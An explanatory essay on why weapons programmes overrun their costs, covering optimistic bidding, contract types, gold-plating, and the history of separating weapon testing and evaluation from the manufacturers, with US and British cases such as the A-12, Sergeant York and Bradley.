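Bidders can mislead officials only if the officials want to believe them or don't know any better, and officials had been warned about the A-12. In November 1990 a Navy lawyer, Chester Paul Beach, reported on how the programme's troubles had been concealed. Analysts had predicted that the firms would exceed the ceiling price, but managers on both sides kept passing up more hopeful figures. Cheney had relied on those figures when he defended the aircraft to Congress that April.

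Britain's best-known account of this problem is Bernard Gray's 2009 *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence*. Gray, a businessman and former Ministry of Defence adviser, found that, on average, equipment programmes cost 40 percent more than planned at their initial approval and took 80 percent longer. He blamed a "conspiracy of optimism" between the ministry and industry. The army, navy and air force compete for one equipment budget, and a low estimate helps each get its projects approved. Contractors want those approvals too, and they know the ministry rarely cancels a project after it starts.

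Officials and companies can understate costs and risks without lying. An officer can accept the most favourable of several estimates, and a company can assume that a new engine will pass its tests first time. Each can point to the other's figure as support. The ministry then has more projects than it can pay for, so it delays some of them to stay within the year's budget. Contractors on the delayed projects must keep their factories and engineers for longer, which raises the final cost again.

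GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) blames a similar problem at the Pentagon on a budget process in which officials must secure long-term money early, sometimes before they know what the military needs. An official who waits for a reliable estimate may lose the money to another programme.

Arms programmes underestimate costs most when money is short, as we would expect if competition for money pushes estimates down. The Pentagon's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) summarises work by the Institute for Defense Analyses on when programmes set their baselines, the estimates against which officials later measure them. Unit costs grew by about 30 percent in programmes that set baselines during tight budgets, against about 10 percent in those that set them when money was easier. Engineers' lack of knowledge seems unlikely to explain the difference, since they would have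 to know much less when budgets are tight.

But the institute had not established the cause, and there are other possible explanations. A programme that starts when budgets are tight may later face more cuts to its yearly funding or to the number of weapons ordered, and either can raise the cost of each weapon. Officials choosing among many proposals are also more likely to pick a programme whose estimates are honest but very optimistic.

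### How far did costs rise?

Cost growth depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. An estimate made when a missile is still a sketch will usually be much further from the final cost than one made after engineers have flown a prototype. The three best-known sets of US figures start from different points, so they do not show a trend.

In a 1962 study, Peck and Scherer compared the actual cost and duration of development with the original estimates for twelve weapon programmes, mostly from the 1950s. On average, development cost 3.2 times the estimate and took 36 percent longer. The sample is small, and they chose the programmes for detailed case studies rather than at random, but an average cost overrun of 220 percent is far too large to blame on a few unlucky projects.

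The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, later studied completed weapons programmes from about three decades. It measured cost growth from "Milestone B", the point at which the Pentagon approves full development, usually after some years of preliminary engineering. Costs still grew by an average of 46 percent, according to a summary of the 2006 study in DefenceTalk. RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* concluded that the Pentagon and the armed services had a systematic bias toward underestimating costs.

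RAND looked only at completed programmes because unfinished ones have not yet incurred all their extra costs, so including them would understate average cost growth. But the completed programmes began long ago. Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, therefore examined ongoing programmes too, and found that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades without significant improvement.

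GAO assesses current Pentagon programmes every year. Its July 2026 assessment had cost data for 72 of the largest. Since the previous year, cost estimates had risen by a total of $122 billion for 46 of them and fallen by a total of $47 billion for 16. The other ten reported no change. These figures cover only one year's changes, so a programme that doubled in cost five years ago and has been steady since would show no increase.

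Cost-growth totals also include increases that have nothing to do with low bids. Ford-class carriers added a great deal to the total because the Navy now plans to buy more of them. The estimate for the Long Range Standoff weapon, a new nuclear cruise missile, rose by $347 million after Air Force leaders stretched production by a year to ease their near-term budget. Some decreases are equally misleading. The cost of the Army's M-10 Booker armoured vehicle programme fell by 62 percent because the Army cancelled it.

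The Department of Defense reports that, after adjusting for changes in quantity, growth in the unit production cost of its median major weapon fell from 7 percent in 2013 to zero in 2018. That improvement may not extend to development or to the biggest programmes, since the department also found that larger programmes tended to have more growth in research and development funding. A few large overruns can cost taxpayers billions without affecting the median.

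### Did cost-plus contracts cause the overruns?

Many politicians blame the cost-plus contract because it gives suppliers only a weak incentive to economise. President Obama told agencies in 2009 to prefer fixed prices, and the 2026 executive order went further. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a supplier on cost-plus also has less to lose from a low estimate.

Early studies seemed to show that incentive contracts saved money. A 1966 study reviewed by Arnold and colleagues compared 93 fixed-fee contracts with 43 incentive contracts. Cost growth was 6.3 percentage points lower under the incentive contracts, but fees were 2.8 points higher, which left an apparent saving of 3.5 points. Two years later, a RAND analyst examined 1,007 Air Force contracts and found that fixed-price incentive contracts saved 2.1 points after fees. But neither study found that cost growth was lower when suppliers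 bore a larger share of the overrun. If the incentives caused the savings, stronger incentives should usually have saved more.

One possible reason, which Williamson suspected, is that suppliers facing a penalty for overruns hold out for a higher target cost. Arnold and colleagues add another, which they call risk sorting, in which the rules steer the least predictable work towards cost-plus. A contract for the two-hundredth copy of a fighter will probably have a fixed price and little cost growth, while one for a new kind of missile will probably repay costs and have a lot of cost growth. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the type of contract caused the difference.

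Their own data are confusing. The table shows final cost divided by initial cost for major weapons contracts completed between 1969 and 2007. An award fee is a fee that officials set after judging the supplier's work.

| Contract | Average final cost ÷ initial cost | Number of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost plus fixed fee | 1.04 | 8 |
| Cost plus award fee | 1.87 | 4 |
| Cost plus incentive fee | 1.89 | 29 |
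| Fixed price with shared overruns | 1.16 | 26 |
| Fixed price | 1.23 | 69 |

Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which should control costs worst, had the least cost growth, but eight contracts are too few to tell us much. Three fixed-price contracts for fighters and jet engines recorded final costs four to six times above the initial figure. Without them, the fixed-price average falls to 1.08. Results vary so much within each type that the averages are little help in predicting a particular contract's cost.

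Arnold and colleagues also studied a sample of 294 contracts and found no statistically significant relationship between contract type and cost performance. Officials had often replaced the original budget with a new one, which erased earlier overruns from the measure. They did this in 80 percent of the fixed-price contracts and 77 percent of those with a fixed fee, but in only 64 to 69 percent of those with incentive or award fees. Incentives might therefore have helped in ways that the main comparison did not show. Most of the fixed-price development contracts came from the 1980s, and Arnold and colleagues think officials chose the wrong contract type for them.

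The Pentagon reached much the same view in its 2013 review of major programmes. According to the consultancy Redstone GCI, the reviewers found no contract type that controlled costs better than the others, particularly in development and early production. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said fixed-price contracts were "not a magic bullet".

This is reasonable evidence against the claim that cost-plus contracts caused most of the overruns. The C-5A, A-12 and KC-46 all had price ceilings or fixed prices and overran anyway. It is weaker evidence that contract type makes no difference, because contract types were not assigned at random and cost growth leaves out any waste that both sides included in the first estimate. The formula for effort predicts that a supplier on a fixed fee will make little effort to economise, and such a supplier can spend more than necessary and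 still finish on target. Arnold and colleagues think that only deliberate experiments by contracting officials could show whether incentives reduce the cost itself.

### Were the low figures dishonest?

Honest firms could also produce low estimates. Suppose three firms estimate a job that will really cost $100 million. Their engineers are competent and unbiased, but the work is new, so each estimate could fall anywhere between $70 million and $130 million. Each firm bids its estimate. On average the lowest of the three bids will be $85 million, and a firm that wins at that price will overrun by about 18 percent. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the contest tends to select the firm that has underestimated the cost the most.

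For n bidders whose estimates spread evenly over a range of w on either side of the true cost c, the average lowest bid is

c − w × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

More bidders or more uncertainty therefore makes the winning bid lower. With six bidders instead of three, the winning bid would average about $79 million and the overrun would be 27 percent. Experienced firms should learn to add a margin for this under a fixed price, because otherwise they lose money. If the government repays their costs, they have much less reason to learn, and the government pays for the overrun.

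The same selection can happen inside a defence ministry. If a dozen teams propose weapons and the budget covers four, teams whose estimates are low by accident are more likely to be funded. This could help explain why cost growth is worse after lean years, even if nobody lied.

But honest error would have to be very large to produce the average overruns that RAND found. With three competitors, an overrun of 46 percent requires estimates ranging from about 37 to 163 for a job that costs 100. Engineers might be that uncertain at the start of a novel project, but they should be less uncertain at Milestone B, after years of preliminary work. RAND also measured overruns from an official estimate, which the Pentagon could have corrected for past errors. After three decades of mostly underestimating costs, a forecaster who wanted to be accurate would have started raising the estimates.

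The failure to correct low estimates suggests that many people preferred them, which is a weaker charge than fraud. In most programmes nobody can show what a bidder privately expected. The tanker is an exception, because Boeing's own forecast passed the ceiling within months. Within the same company, engineers may believe in the design while managers choose a figure from the lower half of the engineers' range because they want the production contract.

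Refusing to pay for later changes may deter a firm that deliberately bids low and plans to recover its losses that way. But a firm that has made an honest mistake will bid just as low and then run out of money, as Lockheed nearly did. An estimate from someone who does not gain from starting the project is useful in either case. For the new nuclear cruise missile, whose developer is on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's estimate of future production costs was $1.9 billion higher than the Air Force's. GAO reports that the Air Force's programme officials now accept the higher estimate as the basis for their 2027 budget request.

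## What is gold-plating, and who causes it?

The twelve weapons programmes in Peck and Scherer's 1962 study had large cost overruns, but they exceeded their promised performance more often than they fell short of it. Lichtenberg (1989), in *How Elastic Is the Government's Demand for Weapons?*, infers that officials cared most about performance and least about cost. Part of an overrun may therefore pay for useful improvements, which count as gold-plating only if they are worth less than they cost.

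People also use the term more loosely, to describe a buyer asking for more than it needs, a supplier engineering more than the buyer asked for, or a supplier padding the hours it bills.

The VH-71, a helicopter that the US Navy ordered for the president, is an example of a buyer asking for too much. Defense Mirror's *Good Omens for Presidential Helicopter Competition* quotes Defense Secretary Robert Gates as saying the cost of 23 helicopters had risen from $6.5 billion to over $13 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in June 2009 after spending close to $3 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2011). The Navy had planned a simple version, followed by a more capable one. The Congressional Research Service's *VH-71/VXX Presidential Helicopter Program* cites a House committee's view that the simple version would meet all the president's normal requirements. But that view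 covered only normal travel, and a president escaping an attack on Washington might need more.

The supplier of the Hawk, a British training jet, went beyond the request. Smith (2022), in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, says the company designed the jet to carry weapons, which a trainer doesn't need, because it hoped to export the Hawk as a combat aircraft. The company financed the development itself and sold most of the more than 900 Hawks abroad, so the extra engineering was probably a good investment. Under a cost-plus contract, the Royal Air Force could have ended up paying for that engineering.

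Padding can be fraud. In 2018 Northrop Grumman paid $27.45 million to settle US government claims that, on two battlefield communications contracts, it had billed the Air Force for hours that employees in the Middle East had not worked. Perhaps more often, employees work the hours they bill but achieve little. In 1984 an Air Force engineer who had helped to assess the inefficiency of a Hughes missile plant in Arizona told a Senate subcommittee that cutting waste in defence plants could save the government $50 billion a year, according to POGO's *Defense Procurement Information Papers*. That would have been nearly 30 percent of the Pentagon's annual purchases.

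Nobody defends padding, because it doesn't improve the weapon. The other two kinds of excess usually do improve the weapon somewhat, just as a buyer might learn more about an AI model from an extra test. It is much harder to say when the improvement is too small to justify the price.

### How sensible decisions can produce too much quality

Excess quality may arise because officers enjoy advanced weapons, as some drivers enjoy fast cars. Rogerson (1990), in *Quality vs. Quantity in Military Procurement*, showed that it can also arise from the way governments organise the decision, even if officers get no such enjoyment.

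In Hirao's *Quality versus quantity in arms races*, the government lets the military choose the quality of weapons, since the military has the expertise. The government decides how many to buy only after the military has chosen the design, so the military can use the design to influence that decision.

Suppose an air force can develop a plain fighter that costs $50 million or an advanced one that costs $100 million. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for what each fleet would be worth to the country's defence.

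| Spending | Plain fighters | Defence value | Value minus cost | Advanced fighters | Defence value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 12 | 7 | 50 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 16 | 6 |
| 15 | 300 | 24 | 9 | 150 | 22 | 7 |
| 20 | 400 | 26 | 6 | 200 | 25 | 5 |

The plain fighter gives a better defence at every level of spending. The legislature wants the largest value minus cost, so it would buy 200 plain fighters or 150 advanced ones, depending on which design the air force offers. The air force wants the strongest defence and doesn't have to pay for it, so it develops the advanced fighter, which would provide $22 billion worth of defence instead of $20 billion. The country spends an extra $5 billion to get $2 billion more in defence.

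By the time the legislature votes, it can buy only the advanced fighter. It could threaten to buy none, but the air force would not believe it, because buying 150 leaves the legislature 7 better off than buying nothing. Both sides would prefer 300 plain fighters, which cost the same $15 billion and provide defence worth 24. But the air force knows that if it developed the plain fighter, the legislature would stop at 200, since the next hundred would cost 5 and add only 4.

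This example assumes that the air force ignores cost, that both sides agree on the value of each fleet, and that nobody can change the design once the price is known. It also assumes that the legislature doesn't cut its order much when the price goes up. If the legislature would buy only 100 advanced fighters, the air force would get a defence worth 16 and would do better with the plain design.

There is some evidence that governments keep buying when costs rise. Lichtenberg studied changes in the planned cost and quantity of 84 major US weapons and estimated that a 1 percent rise in cost reduced the quantity by about 0.55 percent. At that rate, doubling the price would cut the order by about a third and raise total spending by 37 percent. But he left out cost increases that came from improving the weapon, so his estimate describes how officials respond when the same weapon turns out to cost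 more than planned. They might respond differently to a better but more expensive design.

Rogerson suggests that governments could reduce the bias by organising the decisions differently. In the example, the legislature could fix a budget of $10 billion before the air force chose a design. The air force would then choose the plain fighters, because it would get $20 billion of value from them and only $16 billion from advanced ones. This works only if the air force believes that the budget will hold. If it developed the advanced fighter anyway and bought 100, the legislature would gain by paying $5 billion for another 50, because they would add $6 billion of value.

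### Why features accumulate

Suppliers have little reason to object when officials ask for more, because a more elaborate design has a higher estimated cost and so can carry a larger fixed fee. A supplier may also win its next contract by showing what its engineers can do, for example by building an aircraft that flies faster than promised. It has less reason to save money, because under a fixed fee any savings go back to the government.

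Officials also have years to change their minds. The US Navy based its Constellation-class frigate on an existing Franco-Italian design and meant to keep about 85 percent of it. SAN's *US Constellation-class frigate 759 tons heavier than planned* reports that only about 15 percent was left after extensive Navy requirements and other changes. By July 2025 the ship was more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated, according to investigators quoted in Sandboxx's *The Navy may never build any Constellation-class frigates*. Late that year the Navy said it wanted to build no more than two of the ships and buy a frigate based on a Coast Guard design instead (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

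Some of the added weight came from applying US technical standards to a foreign design, and a standard that keeps a damaged ship afloat may well be worth its cost. But the Navy gave up much of the advantage of starting with a finished design. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2025) found that the Navy had nearly doubled its shipbuilding budget over 20 years without increasing the number of ships. We would expect this from Rogerson's model, though inefficient shipyards could produce the same result.

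Several buyers can make the problem worse, because each adds its own requirements. The United States and West Germany began developing a shared tank, the MBT-70, in 1963, but their armies had different ideas of how tanks should fight. The design included a 20 mm anti-aircraft cannon and a 152 mm gun that could also launch missiles. Defense Media Network reports that the cost rose to about $1 million a tank, five times the original estimate. West Germany had left by 1969, and Congress cancelled the programme at the end of 1971. The money wasn't all wasted, because engineers later perfected many of the tank's technologies.

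### The Packard Commission

*A Formula for Action* (1986), a report by the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, described how this happened across the Pentagon. David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, led the group, commonly known as the Packard Commission. It found that the problem began before development. In "user pull", the armed services described the weapon they wanted without enough advice from people who knew what each improvement would cost. In "technology push", a team with a new invention persuaded the services to write a requirement for it. The commission thought both methods led to gold-plating, although it credited technology push with radar, jet engines and the atomic bomb.

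A small team then had to sell the project within the government against competing projects. The commission found that many projects were approved with overstated requirements and understated costs. Gold-plating and low estimates went together because a team could promise an impressive weapon only if nobody examined the price closely.

Officials next wrote specifications that typically ran to thousands of pages. Bidders could propose improvements within the specification, but had little encouragement to suggest dropping an expensive item. Once work began, advocates for reliability, military standards and other causes could each make demands on the programme manager without being responsible for the final cost. Because development took 10 to 15 years, the services had to guess at distant threats. They tended to guess high, which added features and slowed development further.

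The commission did not expect fixed prices to solve gold-plating. Most production contracts and many development contracts already had fixed prices, and the commission warned that a fixed price could keep excessive requirements in place by making it hard to accept lower performance in return for lower cost.

As evidence that the Pentagon could do better, the commission cited four commercial projects, including the IBM 360 computer and the Boeing 767 airliner, that were about as complex as a major weapon but took half as long to develop. It found that managers of successful commercial projects talked to their customers throughout and, with the customer's agreement, gave up some performance to stay on budget and on schedule. But the comparison included only commercial successes, so it probably exaggerates the gap. The commission also noted that average cost growth was lower in major defence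 programmes than in many civil projects, such as highways and public buildings.

### Kaldor's "baroque" weapons

The British scholar Mary Kaldor put more of the blame on the arms industry's place in the economy. In *The Baroque Arsenal* (1981), she argued that arms makers kept refining the same basic machines, with each improvement costing more and adding less. American warplanes and warships still had much the same missions as in the Second World War, but the planes cost roughly 100 times as much and the ships 15 to 20 times as much, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Her examples include the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and the Trident submarine, according to Kirkus Reviews.

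Kaldor thought military planners expected the next war to resemble the last one and, in peacetime, could not test that expectation in combat. The manufacturers had a single customer, which rewarded them more for a small increase in engine thrust than for a much cheaper way to build the engine. Pendergrast (1984) explains that the manufacturers' influence over the government came from their financial weakness rather than from high profits. A government that fears losing its only tank maker has a reason to order another tank, and the new tank has to do more than the old one to justify the expense.

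Rogerson's model can explain why a single weapon is too elaborate, but Kaldor also explains why each generation is a more elaborate version of the one before. Her evidence on whether the improvements were worth the money is weaker. A modern fighter can do things that no number of 1944 fighters could, so a hundredfold rise in price doesn't prove waste.

Her alternative was also uncertain. She expected small units with precision-guided weapons to make most tanks, aircraft and warships obsolete, but the review objected that such weapons had been neither cheap nor especially reliable. Cheap drones have destroyed many tanks in Ukraine since 2022, which fits her prediction better, but this came four decades after she made it.

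### The case for high specifications

The same review predicted that military officers would dismiss Kaldor's argument because she paid too little attention to the Soviet threat. Weapon designers cannot know which war their weapons will be used in. Smith points out that British planners after 1945 prepared to fight the Soviet Union, but British forces fought in Korea, the Falklands, Iraq and Afghanistan, among other places. In 1981 the government planned to scrap ships that the navy used the following year to retake the Falklands. Smith compares defence spending to home insurance, which is not wasted if the house never burns down.

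Weapons also stay in service for a long time. The US Air Force has flown the B-52 bomber since 1955 and hopes to keep it until 2050. Capacity that looked unnecessary when engineers designed an aircraft may prove useful for carrying equipment invented later. *Is there a bias toward excessive quality in defense procurement? (2001)* presents a model in which apparently excessive quality could result simply from when officials must decide and what they know at the time.

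Falling behind an enemy can do more harm than overspending. If enemy missiles can easily shoot down a bomber, buying more of the same bomber mostly adds to the losses. Better weapons may also discourage a rival from buying its own. Hirao extends Rogerson's model to two countries and finds that the stronger country's military may choose higher quality for this reason. But the military also has a reason to hold quality down, because its own government might otherwise cut the order. The effect on the rival matters more when the stakes of the conflict are high.

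Numbers matter as well as quality. In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a rule that the strength of a force using aimed fire is proportional to the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. An army half the size of its opponent would therefore need units four times as good to match it. Real battles don't follow this rule exactly, and Smith cites a study of the American Civil War that found numbers mattered less than whether units could get into action and inflict losses.

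The insurance argument can also be made against gold-plating, because money spent on one risk cannot cover another. Smith reports that British troops in Iraq were short of body armour. A third of the urgent purchases for the fighting there filled gaps that the ministry had already identified but ranked too low to fund, while overspending on large projects crowded out smaller items.

### Telling prudence from gold-plating

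Records from the time of the decision are better evidence of gold-plating than the combat record, because a feature that nobody used in a war may still have been worth buying. If officers knew that a longer range would mean 20 fewer aircraft or a two-year delay, and still wanted it, they were probably being prudent. Gold-plating is more likely if nobody had worked out the tradeoffs, or if the official reason for the feature kept changing while the feature stayed the same. After the VH-71, the Pentagon delayed the replacement helicopter to balance requirements, cost and schedule first, according to GAO's *Presidential Helicopter Acquisition* (2012).

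The armed services could also test fleets of equal cost against each other, such as 300 plain fighters against 150 advanced ones. The results would depend on the enemy the organisers assumed, so people with no stake in either design should choose the scenarios.

Another test is whether requirements change when the buying rules change but the threat doesn't. If an air force asked for fewer features once it had to pay for them from a fixed budget, its earlier requests would look more like gold-plating. Clemens and Rogers (2020), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, studied patents for artificial limbs around the American Civil War and the First World War. They found that inventors focused on the qualities buyers wanted in each war, and concluded that purchasing arrangements can influence whether inventors pursue quality or low cost.

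Comparing countries is less conclusive. Hirao quotes the defence analyst Jacques Gansler, who found that European countries developed cheaper and less capable aircraft than the United States. Both faced the Soviet Union, but the Europeans could also count on American help, so they may have managed with plainer aircraft partly because the Americans had bought the advanced ones.

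## What happened when arms makers tested or certified their own work?

To decide whether a weapon is worth its price, a government needs an honest assessment of how well it works. But the manufacturer wants to sell the weapon, and the armed service that ordered it may want a favourable assessment almost as much. Since the 1950s the US government has tried to separate the people who judge a weapon from the people who sell it. Where it could not, it has often made suppliers certify their own claims and penalised them for false ones.

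### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

In February 1954 a committee of experts told the Air Force it could have an intercontinental missile by 1960. According to a review declassified by the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, neither industry nor the Air Force had enough skilled people to manage such a project. The Air Force therefore hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the firms building the missile and make sure their parts worked together. Ramo-Wooldridge saw those firms' private data and influenced what they built, so the Air Force barred it from making missile hardware.

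The Atlas and Thor missiles both flew before the end of 1957, well ahead of the committee's forecast, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995). But Ramo-Wooldridge had taken much of its money from Thompson Products, which made missile parts and had not agreed to any ban. In 1958 the two merged to form TRW, which put the advisory work in a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories. The Air Force's adviser then had access to the secrets of many firms that its parent company could compete with.

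Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961) quotes critics who saw the adviser as "another private contractor pursuing its stockholders' interests first". The objection held even without proof of bad advice, because if an honest decision happened to help the adviser's parent company, other firms would still be suspicious and might stop cooperating. In 1959 a House committee acknowledged the success of the early missile programme, but said the adviser, a subsidiary, had to become a non-profit to keep working for the Air Force.

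TRW refused to give up its subsidiary. At the Air Force's request, a group of private citizens founded the non-profit Aerospace Corporation in June 1960. Three-quarters of its staff came from the TRW subsidiary, so the Air Force kept most of the same experts under a new employer.

Aerospace had no contract with the missile makers, so it needed another way to make them cooperate. Jensen explains in *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* that the Air Force wrote clauses into the makers' own contracts requiring them to attend Aerospace's meetings, answer its technical questions and accept its direction. Aerospace promised to protect the makers' trade secrets as carefully as its own, but warned that it would disclose those secrets to the government if it had to. Its staff in sensitive jobs regularly reported their outside interests. Jensen thought that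 industry and government had both received these policies well, though he was Aerospace's general counsel.

In 1967 the government began calling Aerospace and similar bodies federally funded research and development centres, or FFRDCs. Under a 1984 definition, the government normally provides at least 70 percent of such a centre's funding and lets it see data that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, the centre does not make products or compete with private companies.

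An FFRDC has no hardware to sell, but it still depends heavily on one customer. In 1961 the Army wanted to remove the head of its Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University ran. The university refused, so the two sides ended the contract, and the Army transferred the staff and their work to a new body, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC). A senior analyst joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate", according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

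A government also needs its own experts to tell good advice from bad. In April 1962 the budget director, David Bell, recommended that the government continue to rely heavily on contractors. But he warned that it needed enough expertise to judge their technical advice rather than simply adopt it, as Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) recounts. Government laboratories were losing that expertise, partly because contractors were competing for the same scientists.

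### Rules against conflicting roles

An organisational conflict of interest arises when an organisation has two or more conflicting roles, according to *Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (Gordon, 2005). The Department of Defense's *Rules for the Avoidance of Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (1963) cited Bell's report and generalised the lesson of Ramo-Wooldridge. Under these rules, a company that set a system's specifications, evaluated its test data and directed the other contractors could not supply the system or any major part of it.

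The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) still contained the rule in March 2026, along with an example from 1963. In that example, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's power plant may not sell the Navy propellers for it, but may sell equipment for other parts of the submarine. Under the same regulation, a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not advise any of the applicants at the same time or for a reasonable period afterwards.

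These rules have large exceptions. A company that develops new equipment may write the specification for it and then supply it, because officials regard its head start as unavoidable. The clause on evaluation is about judging bids and does not stop a manufacturer from testing its own product. It allows a company to judge its own bid or a competitor's if there are proper safeguards. An agency head can also waive any of these rules when applying them would not serve the government's interest.

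### The Sergeant York gun

In 1977 the US Army began buying a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, later named the Sergeant York, to protect its tanks and troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To get it quickly, the Army planned less testing than usual before production and left the two competing manufacturers largely alone, with a two-day design review at each company once a quarter. In 1981 Ford Aerospace won a fixed-price contract to finish development, which also gave the Army options to buy the first three batches. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) puts the planned purchase at 614 guns for about $4 billion.

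The contract tied each option to a calendar date instead of a test result. Costs stayed fairly stable, which GAO attributed mostly to the fixed prices. But officials were reluctant to lose those prices by waiting for more tests. A check in the winter of 1981–82 did not show that Ford had corrected all the faults in its prototypes, but the Army still ordered the first batch in May.

The Army's testers also planned a seven-month test of reliability and durability, but abandoned it after three attempts because they judged the prototype unfit for testing. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the project manager and Ford then ran a smaller version of the test together. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called this a departure from normal procedure.

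Congress received an incomplete account of the testing. To measure durability and reliability, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive a gun 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds, for lack of time, and drove less than 300 miles, because parts kept failing. The data sheet for Congress showed only that there had been fewer test events than planned. Disorganisation may partly explain this, since Connor found that several Army groups were reporting test results piecemeal and nobody was responsible for combining them.

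In 1984 Ford assessed its own tests against 26 specifications and acknowledged some shortfalls. It counted 18 specifications as met, three as missed or only partly met, and five as undecided. A bigger problem was that no test had yet shown how the gun would perform in a realistic battle. The Pentagon delayed the third batch until it had better evidence. A five-day trial in July 1984 was too short and artificial to provide it, so the Army ran two much larger tests, which ended in mid-1985.

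The first test checked the gun against the specifications in its contract. It met 141 of the 163 tested, but Army evaluators considered seven of the misses particularly significant. The second test was a mock battle in which soldiers operated the gun against aircraft playing the enemy. The table gives some results from both tests.

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | 260 | 36 |
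| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average time to repair | 1 hour or less | 2 hours |

In the mock battle, helicopters hovered beyond the gun's range and hit the troops the gun was supposed to protect. Ford had given an unusually broad warranty, which required it to correct even design faults without raising the price. But the warranty only covered the gun's ability to meet its specifications under controlled conditions. Ford could still have met the contract with a gun that was useless in battle, without owing the Army anything more.

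Several groups of officials evaluated the mock battle and reached different conclusions. The Army centre that wrote the first evaluation counted more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft and found the gun ineffective. An Army test agency then left out some trials because it judged that the aircraft in them had posed no threat. It concluded that the gun met the Army's standard of cutting losses by 27 to 36 percent compared with an older gun, the Vulcan, but acknowledged that the standard had limitations. In the Army's official evaluation, the office of its civilian head called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention those limitations.

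The Army's verdict therefore became more favourable as it moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon told GAO that the later evaluators had more complete and more valid results, which may explain part of the change. But a new test office outside the Army reviewed the same data and found the gun was only a marginal improvement and did not adequately protect the troops. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that finding and cancelled the programme in August 1985. By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion, according to Time.

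The Army had a reasonable complaint about the mock battle. Its under secretary, James Ambrose, told Stars and Stripes (1985) that a gun with a range of four kilometres obviously could not hit helicopters six kilometres away. He thought Soviet pilots could rarely hit anything from that distance over the cloudy, hilly parts of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometres the standard. Independent testers also have to choose their assumptions, and a different choice might have made the gun look better, though it would not have made it break down less often.

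The hurried schedule did not cause the gun's failure either. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System in much the same way and had it in service within about six years. GAO points out that the launcher was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no moving targets to hit. The Army had also planned time to test production models before it approved full production.

### The Bradley vehicle

The Army, the customer for the Bradley infantry carrier, ran the disputed tests of the vehicle itself. FMC Corporation built the Bradley with aluminium armour, and troops inside rode close to fuel, missiles and other ammunition. In 1984 James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the Secretary of Defense, pressed the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat.

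Burton wrote in his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), that the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory filled the fuel tanks with water and used ammunition that could not explode, and that the Army tried to have him posted to Alaska. The laboratory had a scientific argument for testing this way, which was that its engineers needed data for their computer models on what the warhead did to each part, and a vehicle that burns out leaves little evidence of this. But fire and exploding ammunition were among the greatest dangers to the crew, so a test without them could not show how many soldiers would survive.

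Under pressure from Congress, the Army began firing at Bradleys that carried live fuel and ammunition. It then added armour, fitted liners to catch flying fragments, and moved some of the ammunition. Burton was involved in the dispute and his memoir is one-sided, but these changes suggest that the realistic tests were useful. In 1986 Congress required such tests for major weapons before full production, with vehicles carrying all the flammable and explosive material they would normally carry in combat.

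The Army's laboratory did not stand to profit from FMC's sales, but the Army had chosen the Bradley, defended it to Congress and planned to buy thousands. A government that tests a product in-house can avoid the manufacturer's bias and still have a strong bias of its own.

### A test office outside the armed services

The office whose finding Weinberger accepted was then less than two years old. Congress had created it in September 1983, after years of complaints that the armed services were too easy on their own weapons. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Operational tests put ordinary troops in charge of a weapon under realistic conditions, whereas developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults.

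Under the 1983 law, a major weapon cannot enter full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director cannot veto a weapon, so the Secretary can still buy it after a damning report, but Congress will have the same report. GAO noticed a gap in the law, which did not require this report before the smaller initial batches. The Army had ordered 146 Sergeant Yorks before the decisive tests, and by that stage a programme has factories, workers and supporters in Congress.

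Later in the 1980s Congress also barred employees of a major weapon's contractor from helping to run operational tests of that weapon. In the five-day trial of the Sergeant York, Ford had done maintenance and repairs and processed the test data. The law makes an exception for work that the military plans to have contractors do in combat, such as maintaining a complicated radar. It also limits the Pentagon's hiring of test advisers who helped develop the same weapon. Contractors still do much of the developmental testing, because they have to fix the faults.

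These laws guarantee the office's role but not its size. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The office had been overseeing roughly 250 programmes, so the cut raised the load from fewer than three programmes per person to more than five. Only Congress can remove the director's legal duties, so the smaller staff has to produce the same reports, probably by watching fewer tests and relying more on what the armed services and contractors provide.

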